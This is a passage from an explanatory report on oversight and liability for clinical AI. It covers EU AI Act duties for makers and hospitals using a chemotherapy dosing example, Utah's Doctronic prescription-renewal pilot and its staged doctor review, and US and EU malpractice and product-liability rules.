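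The maker must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias that Article 14 names. A warning in the manual is easy to supply but may achieve little, since in the trial by Qazi and colleagues wrong advice lowered the scores even of physicians trained in AI. A maker could instead have the oncologist enter her own dose before seeing the tool's. Article 14 allows this design but does not specifically require it.

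An overseer must be free to disregard or reverse the output, or to decide not to use the system for a particular patient. The maker therefore cannot lock an oncologist into the recommended dose. It is harder to judge whether a tool would comply if it required her to fill in three screens of justification for every change. She could still reject the dose, but the extra work might make her oversight less effective.

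Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely. Switching off advisory software is simple, but patients still need their chemotherapy that day. The hospital therefore needs doctors and pharmacists who can work out doses without the tool, and regular use of the tool might weaken that ability.

Article 14's only rule on staffing covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, and there is no equivalent rule for chemotherapy. Two qualified people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

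### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to use the system according to the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support." Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover three of the four things a reviewer needs: access to the basis for the advice, the skill to judge it and the freedom to reject it. They cover the fourth, time, only if "support" includes time.

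If the hospital controls the system's input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use could endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the maker and then the authorities.

The hospital must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for chemotherapy, because a cancer that returns after too low a dose may not show up for years.

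Before the chemotherapy tool goes into use, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to tell the affected staff, including the oncology nurses, and their representatives about it. Article 26 also requires organizations to inform people when AI helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. It therefore doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about the chemotherapy tool, although other laws may.

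### Duties for the chemotherapy tool

Neither article places a duty directly on the oncologist. Her duties come from national medical law, professional standards and her employment contract. The table shows how the work would be divided once both articles apply.

| Task | Maker | Hospital | Oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the limits | Describe the cancers, drugs and patients covered by its tests, and any known failures | Train staff and restrict the tool to its intended uses | Recognize when her patient falls outside them |
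| Check the dose | Display the calculation and the data behind it | Keep weights and test results up to date | Compare the dose with her own assessment |
| Guard against automation bias | Make users aware of it through design and instructions | Assign trained people and support them | Reach her own judgment before signing |
| Reject advice | Let users change or ignore any dose | Give her the authority to do so | Refuse a dose she cannot justify |
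| Respond to faults | Provide a safe way to stop the tool and investigate reports | Monitor it, suspend it if necessary and report incidents | Report suspicious doses and treat patients without it |

A single error can involve all three. A common formula for body surface area is

surface area in m² = √(height in cm × weight in kg / 3,600).

Suppose a patient is 170 centimeters tall and has gone from 90 to 70 kilograms, but the record still contains the old weight. The formula gives a body surface area of 2.06 square meters instead of 1.82, so the dose is about 13% too high. The hospital should have updated the weight, and the software's maker should display it with its date. The oncologist has the best chance of noticing the error, because she can see that the patient has lost weight.

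Finding a fault that affects many patients slightly, like the one in QRISK2, is mainly a job for the maker, through testing, and the hospital, through monitoring.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For medical devices, it delayed the duties by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028.

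| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11 | Applies now, with transition periods for some older devices |
| Article 4 of the AI Act, on staff knowledge of AI | Applies now, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI devices that need a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

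For now, the maker of the chemotherapy tool must meet the device rules, which require clinical evidence, instructions for use and reports of serious incidents. Under Article 4, the maker and the hospital must also take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, although the earlier version of the article required them to ensure a sufficient one.

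Many tools may remain exempt even after August 2028. If a model is already on the market by then, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The maker can keep selling new copies of the unchanged model, so a private hospital could install one in 2030 without any duties under Article 26. The exemption also gives makers a reason to put off major improvements. The 2030 deadline would apply to public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

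### The proposed revision of the device rules

The AI Act may never apply in this form to the chemotherapy tool. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would revise the device rules and move them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission adopted a further act restoring specific requirements.

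The Omnibus has already done this for machinery. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, Parliament also wanted to integrate the AI requirements for medical devices into the device rules during those negotiations, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements and prevailed. The Omnibus does require the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where the device rules already give equivalent protection, so that the Commission can limit some duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26.

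The revision is not yet law. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, notes that several governments support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, while some want to add powers to set AI requirements for this sector. The governments had not yet agreed on a common position, and Parliament was aiming to vote on its own in early 2027.

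Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules tailored to medical devices. The committee also wants rules for health institutions on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices.

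Separate rules for hospitals would matter because the approach used for machinery would leave a gap in their duties. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and several other duties of makers, but it is not required to carry over Article 26. If the Commission did the same for medical devices, the maker of the chemotherapy tool would still have to enable human oversight, but the hospital would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to it.

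The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). This change is unlikely to apply to a tool that can recommend a fatal dose, but it could exempt some less risky software from outside assessment.

### Does the duty provide time for oversight?

Even if a maker enables oversight, hospital staff may not have time to carry it out. Suppose the chemotherapy tool recommends 40 doses a day and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Checking them all would take a qualified person four hours a day. If the hospital schedules only one hour, that person has 90 seconds per dose and will have to approve many doses without a proper check, even though the maker may have complied fully with Article 14.

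*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A maker has little influence over how many patients a hospital books or how many oncologists it employs. Enforcement is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize automation bias.

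Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 26 puts part of this burden on the hospital. An oncologist with 90 seconds per dose arguably lacks "the necessary support," however well trained she is. But the article does not mention time or staff numbers, and it preserves the hospital's freedom to organize its own resources, which a hospital could cite to defend its schedule. The better reading is that the hospital must carry out the oversight measures specified by the maker but may choose how.

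The maker could therefore specify the human oversight in its instructions, for example by requiring a pharmacist to recalculate every dose. The hospital would then have to provide the pharmacist. Makers have a commercial reason to avoid such instructions, because hospitals often buy software to save staff time. A notified body could counter this incentive by asking how the maker expects overseers to catch a dangerous dose.

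The Omnibus also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. These guidelines could state that support includes enough time for review. Inspectors could then compare the number of recommendations in the tool's logs with the hours the hospital sets aside for checking them.

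## Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah, and who is liable for errors

The European rules assume that a qualified person will oversee high-risk software while it is in use. A pilot program in Utah aims to let software renew prescriptions before any clinician reviews them. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the service for patients who already take a drug for a chronic condition. Seven months after launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the early results describe software used under a doctor's review.

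### What the state waived

In 2024, Utah's legislature passed Senate Bill 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it can grant such relief only together with the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

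The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although titled a draft, it has signatures from October 2025. The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still available on November 19.

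Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may authorize a pharmacist to refill a Utah resident's existing prescription. The licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice, and relaxes parts of the state's telehealth law. A renewal made by the software can name a Doctronic clinician who never considered it. The division also promises not to discipline her merely for being the named prescriber, provided she had no direct contact with the patient.

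The agreement preserves every legal remedy, including the right to sue, for people harmed by the software. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the software and requires the company to cover claims against the two state agencies. Doctronic loses the waiver's protection if it breaks the terms and cannot fix the problem. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

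### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for more recent prescriptions. If her doctor has changed the dose since the label was printed, the case goes to a clinician.

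The software next asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests the drug requires. It also checks her allergies and other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient pays $4.

Between 190 and 192 drugs are eligible for the program, depending on the account. Many are low-risk, such as vitamin D and allergy tablets. Others need closer attention, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and diabetes pills that can push blood sugar too low. In slides for the state's medical licensing board, Boyd, who directs the AI office, says one drug was removed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*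 (2026) reports that two were.

Propranolol is also on the list. If a patient who takes it for migraine has since developed asthma, the software would need to find that out. It can ask her, but she may not connect a breathing problem with a headache drug. An asthma inhaler in her prescription history would be a clue if the software checked for one. Her doctor's notes might confirm the asthma, but the agreement does not require the software to have access to them.

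The state considered adding that requirement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access to the patient's existing record against the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a doctor covering for a colleague may also know little about the patient. However, she can usually open the chart when an answer seems odd.

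The software must refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, the patient can ask for one at any point, and the pharmacist can question any renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals come from AI. Knowing this could make them more careful than the pharmacist at UCSF, who could see that a doctor had given approval. The effect may be weaker if the prescription also carries a doctor's name.

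According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company says it does not alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, although the refill data go to Surescripts. A doctor who expected the patient to return when her pills ran out may not learn why she didn't. The agreement limits the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician again, in person or by video.

### When doctors check

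The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in stages.

| Stage | Doctors' review | What a patient receives before the review |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | Nothing |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Possibly the drug |
| After that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Up to a month's supply or more |

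Reports disagree about how much doctors review. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic gives the same figure for requests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the differences.

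It matters a great deal whether the 250 applies to the whole program or to each class. If doctors review *n* decisions and find no dangerous error, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

With 250 decisions, the limit is 1.2%, or about 1 in 84. The drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 decisions in each would mean 2,250 decisions and a limit of about 1 in 750 for the whole program. Reviewing each class also prevents many easy vitamin renewals from being counted as evidence about blood thinners.

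The later samples are better at measuring common problems than at catching rare ones. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 5 are dangerous. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all 5, and a 5% sample has a 77% chance. Sampling high-risk drugs more heavily would help, and so would reviewing quickly. A doctor who finds an error after a week can still keep the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply.

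### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. When they did not approve a renewal the software had recommended, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. Per 1,000 cases, the percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgment | Cases |
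|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Do not renew automatically (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor thought the software too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's headline figure of 97% agreement counts the first two rows. The procedure favors the software because only cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, who could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If two doctors each independently questioned 9% of renewals, 99% of renewals would have at least one doctor's approval, but only 83% would have both.

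The doctors also judged each case on information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about asthma, the propranolol renewal could look fine to every reviewer. Re-interviewing a sample of patients, or comparing their answers with their medical records, would test whether the software asks the right questions. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review.

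Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could adjust the software to approve more of the cases in which it had been too cautious. Those make up about 9% of all requests, so patients would benefit noticeably. But the adjustment could also let through some of the 193 cases that doctors thought the software was right to stop. The published percentages do not show how well the software tells the two groups apart.

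Later figures suggest that the service handled only about a quarter of renewal requests by itself. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September. This is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless many requests ended before the software reached a clinical decision, for example because a drug was not on the list.

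About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

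Doctronic has also said publicly that there were no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals led to no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. The company must report only the harm it becomes aware of, and it may not learn about a patient who faints from low blood pressure and goes to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of Doctronic.

### The licensing board's objection

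On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued on medical grounds that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting, side effects emerge and a better treatment may become available. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated drug for months or years.

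The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review data and comment on future proposals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office and the board later formed a joint working group.

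The reply answers the concern about the program as it stood in April, but not the concern about what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon and that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program.

Doctronic's best argument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If a tired doctor approves forty renewals in ten minutes, software that asks every patient about side effects may well be safer. Some patients also stop taking a drug because they cannot get an appointment, and for someone with high blood pressure, stopping can be more dangerous than a renewal without a checkup.

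The board compares the software with a careful reassessment, while Doctronic compares it with the quick approval that many patients actually get. The pilot does not measure how often ordinary renewals in Utah go wrong, so the software's agreement with the company's doctors cannot show whether it does better or worse than those renewals. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to the software or to their usual clinic and counting missed doses, hospital visits and overdue blood tests.

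Doctronic also cites its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription, which depends on noticing what has changed in a patient who may feel well.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more Utah programs announced on October 5, one of which also renews prescriptions. Another, from Nolla Health, lets software start treatment rather than renew it, by choosing among eight acne creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients beforehand and the next 400 in weekly reviews, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. According to HealthDay, Nolla first met with the licensing board, and a physician the board chooses will oversee the reviews.

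### Independence and harm as separate questions

Doctronic's software in the Utah pilot deals directly with patients, so it cannot use the federal exemption for software that clinicians can independently review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

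On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that offers another way to think about such systems, based on how independently a software function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A drug alert and the Utah system differ mainly in how independently they act. The paper is not guidance, so it does not create duties or exempt any product.

| Function | Independence | Harm if the output is wrong |
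|---|---|---|
| Alert about propranolol and asthma | Low: the doctor decides what to do with the order | Small for a false alarm, serious if a missing alert leaves a dangerous order in place |
| Doctronic with a doctor approving each renewal | Low to moderate: the software prepares the decision | Small for vitamin D, serious for a blood thinner |
| Doctronic with monthly samples | High: the renewal reaches the pharmacy without a doctor | The same as with a doctor approving each renewal |

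The last two rows show why it helps to separate the axes. Removing the doctor does not make a wrong renewal of apixaban any more dangerous to the patient who takes it. It makes the error more likely to reach her. Write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* for the chance that somebody catches an error in time, and *H* for the average harm from one that nobody catches. Then

expected harm per output = *e*(1 − *c*)*H*.

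Suppose 3% of the software's renewals are wrong, close to the share in the first results that neither doctor found appropriate. If doctors catch 80% of the errors, 60 in every 10,000 renewals get through. If only pharmacists check the renewals and they catch 20% of the errors, 240 get through. A program could offset the increase by limiting the software to drugs for which *H* is a quarter as large, but Utah's plan keeps essentially the same list of drugs at every stage.

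A scale of autonomy addresses only part of this. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published one with five levels in November 2026. Numbered levels are convenient for contracts and laws because a state can prohibit a product from exceeding a certain level. But the level alone does not distinguish renewing vitamin D from renewing apixaban. Doctronic's software would also change level as doctors withdrew from review, even if its code stayed the same, so whoever assigns the level has to consider staffing as well as the product.

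The FDA paper also discusses assessing software's competency in a way modeled on how clinicians qualify. A new doctor passes examinations, treats patients under supervision and gradually gains independence. Utah's stages are much like this. The advantage of this approach is that it tests what the software does, whereas the documentation the FDA recommends for independent review mainly describes to clinicians how it works.

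The comparison with a doctor has limits. A resident who handles many kinds of patients well will probably cope with a slightly unusual one, but software can do well on thousands of cases and fail on every patient whose record uses a certain code, as QRISK2 did. A faulty program also repeats its mistake wherever it runs, so it can harm far more patients than one careless doctor. An update can also change the software overnight. A license for software would therefore need to cover a specific version and set of drugs, with new tests after each significant change.

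### Malpractice and product liability

A patient harmed by a wrong renewal may sue the doctor, the company or both. To win a malpractice case in the United States, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty, that care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused her injury. Using software does not change this test. A doctor must explain why it was reasonable to follow the software's bad advice or override its good advice.

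When a patient sues over an ordinary drug alert, the defendant is usually the doctor who dismissed it, and the record shows when she did. A doctor who approves a renewal in the first stage of the Utah pilot is in a similar position. Once doctors only audit samples, the named prescriber may have had no part in a given renewal, and it is uncertain whether a court would find that she owed a duty to a patient whose request she never saw. The state's promise not to discipline her does not bind a court hearing a malpractice claim.

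The patient could also claim that the software was defective. Product liability law covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and for some of these the patient does not have to prove that the company was careless. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, partly because it is intangible, although some have recently let such claims proceed. If a court decides that the software is not a product, the patient has to prove negligence, which may require access to the company's code, tests and internal messages.

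The learned-intermediary doctrine gives makers of drugs and devices a further defense. In most states, a maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. This makes sense for a drug alert whose limits the hospital and its doctors know about, but little sense for a renewal without a doctor, because nobody stands between the company and the patient. Doctronic could point to the doctor who first prescribed the drug as the intermediary, but that doctor may not know about the renewal.

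Federal approval can also protect a device maker from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. This protection usually does not extend to devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway, as most medical AI is. A company operating under a state waiver without FDA approval does not have this protection.

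Courts have settled little about who is liable for AI errors. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she criticizes the Utah contract as unclear about accountability. According to Boyd's slides, the state later changed its terms to clarify liability.

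Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the policy holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Insurance makes a patient who wins her case more likely to be paid, but it does not determine who was at fault. The signed agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum coverage.

### What hospitals have to answer for

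Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees. In many states they also have their own duty to choose and maintain equipment with reasonable care and to train the staff who use it. A hospital that never checked whether a sepsis model worked on its patients could be negligent even if every nurse followed the protocol. A hospital might also have to defend turning off a useful warning to reduce alert fatigue.

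Health care providers that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, must also follow a non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule covers printed flowcharts as well as machine-learning models.

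Using such an input is not automatically illegal. Age belongs in a heart-risk score because older people have more heart attacks, but a formula that raises the threshold for treatment because of a patient's race needs a much better justification. A hospital has to know the inputs before it can judge whether they are justified, and the end of the federal model card requirement will make them harder to find out.

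The rule's duty to search for tools also does not cover some harmful ones, because it depends on the tools' inputs. A model may leave out race and still underestimate illness in poorer neighborhoods if it uses past spending on care as a sign of need. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. Doctronic may fall outside the rule entirely if it takes payment only from patients and receives no federal funds.

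### The European Product Liability Directive

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online, which removes the uncertainty American patients face about whether software counts as one. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she does not have to prove negligence.

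The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the patient presents a plausible claim. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose a record system adds a wrong diagnosis to a patient's heart-risk calculation and she suffers a serious side effect from a drug she did not need. Under the directive, she could ask the court for the software's code tables and test results. The maker could not avoid liability by showing its staff had been careful. It would also remain responsible for defects it introduced in a later update.

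The court must also presume a defect if the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's design requirements for human oversight could become such rules if they ever apply to medical devices.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so older software stays under the previous law. Doctors and hospitals remain subject to national negligence rules. A patient who received a wrong dose may therefore find it easier to sue the software's maker than the hospital that failed to update her weight, even if the hospital was more to blame.

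### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Few real verdicts exist, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who gets AI advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice.

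Participants judged a doctor less liable for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Participants apparently considered both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor agreed with the AI. A doctor worried about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to follow the software when it recommends the usual treatment, even for an unusual patient who needs something else.

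Radiologists face a related risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had detected the bleed, 56% if the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50% if the AI had also missed it.

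The jurors learned only about the case in which the AI was right, whereas a radiologist has to respond to every mark, including the false ones. If 9 marks in 10 are false alarms, dismissing a mark is usually correct, but a trial will nearly always be about a correct mark that the radiologist dismissed. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side with the patient, so lawyers who explain positive predictive value may improve a radiologist's chances of winning.

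These experiments measure first reactions to short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the patient and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims end before a verdict. Doctors may still act on what they expect a jury to think. A radiologist who recalls every woman the software flags protects herself from one kind of lawsuit but orders more needless tests.

### The liability sink and the October comments

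In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians can absorb liability from the people who built and bought the software. The clinician formally makes the decision but may have no practical way to tell that the software's advice is wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, had earlier described a "moral crumple zone," in which human operators take the blame for a system they only partly control.

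The argument is strong for faults like the one in QRISK2, which GPs had little chance of finding. It is weaker when a doctor ignores an obvious sign at the bedside, because a doctor who bore no liability would have less reason to look. Each party's share of liability should reflect what it could have done to prevent the error.

If a court holds Utah's named prescribers liable, they will fit the description almost perfectly. The prescription carries their name, but the software makes the decision, and by design they don't see most of the cases in the final stage. HealthDay reports that in Nolla's pilot, each acne prescription will also carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

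In October 2026, provider groups commenting on the FDA's discussion paper asked for developers to be accountable for their systems. Doctors have made the same demand of the Utah programs. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI that practices medicine alone should be held to "very high standards, just as humans are," and that he doubts it can meet them.

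Developers of ordinary decision support can reasonably object to full liability for every bad outcome. They do not examine the patient, they cannot make a hospital install updates or keep patients' recorded weights current, and a doctor may use the advice for a patient the software was never meant for. Full liability would raise prices and could keep useful products off the market. Developers may also fear that their own safety testing will be used as evidence against them.

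That reply is much weaker when the developer runs the whole service. Doctronic chooses the questions, decides when to escalate, employs or contracts the doctors and collects the fee. It has accepted some responsibility for errors by insuring the AI. Its founders told Politico that they were considering a national route to approval instead of negotiating with each state. Fortune (2026) quotes the Utah official responsible for the program as hoping to learn where AI can safely handle "low-risk interactions in medicine."

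Liability would put a price on that risk. If the average payment for a serious injury were $500,000, for example, a $4 fee would cover the expected payments only if such injuries occurred in fewer than 1 in 125,000 renewals. A company that had to pay for every injury would therefore have reason to look for errors far too rare for 250 reviews to detect. If the cost instead fell on the named doctor, or on patients who could not prove their case, the company would have less reason to look for them.
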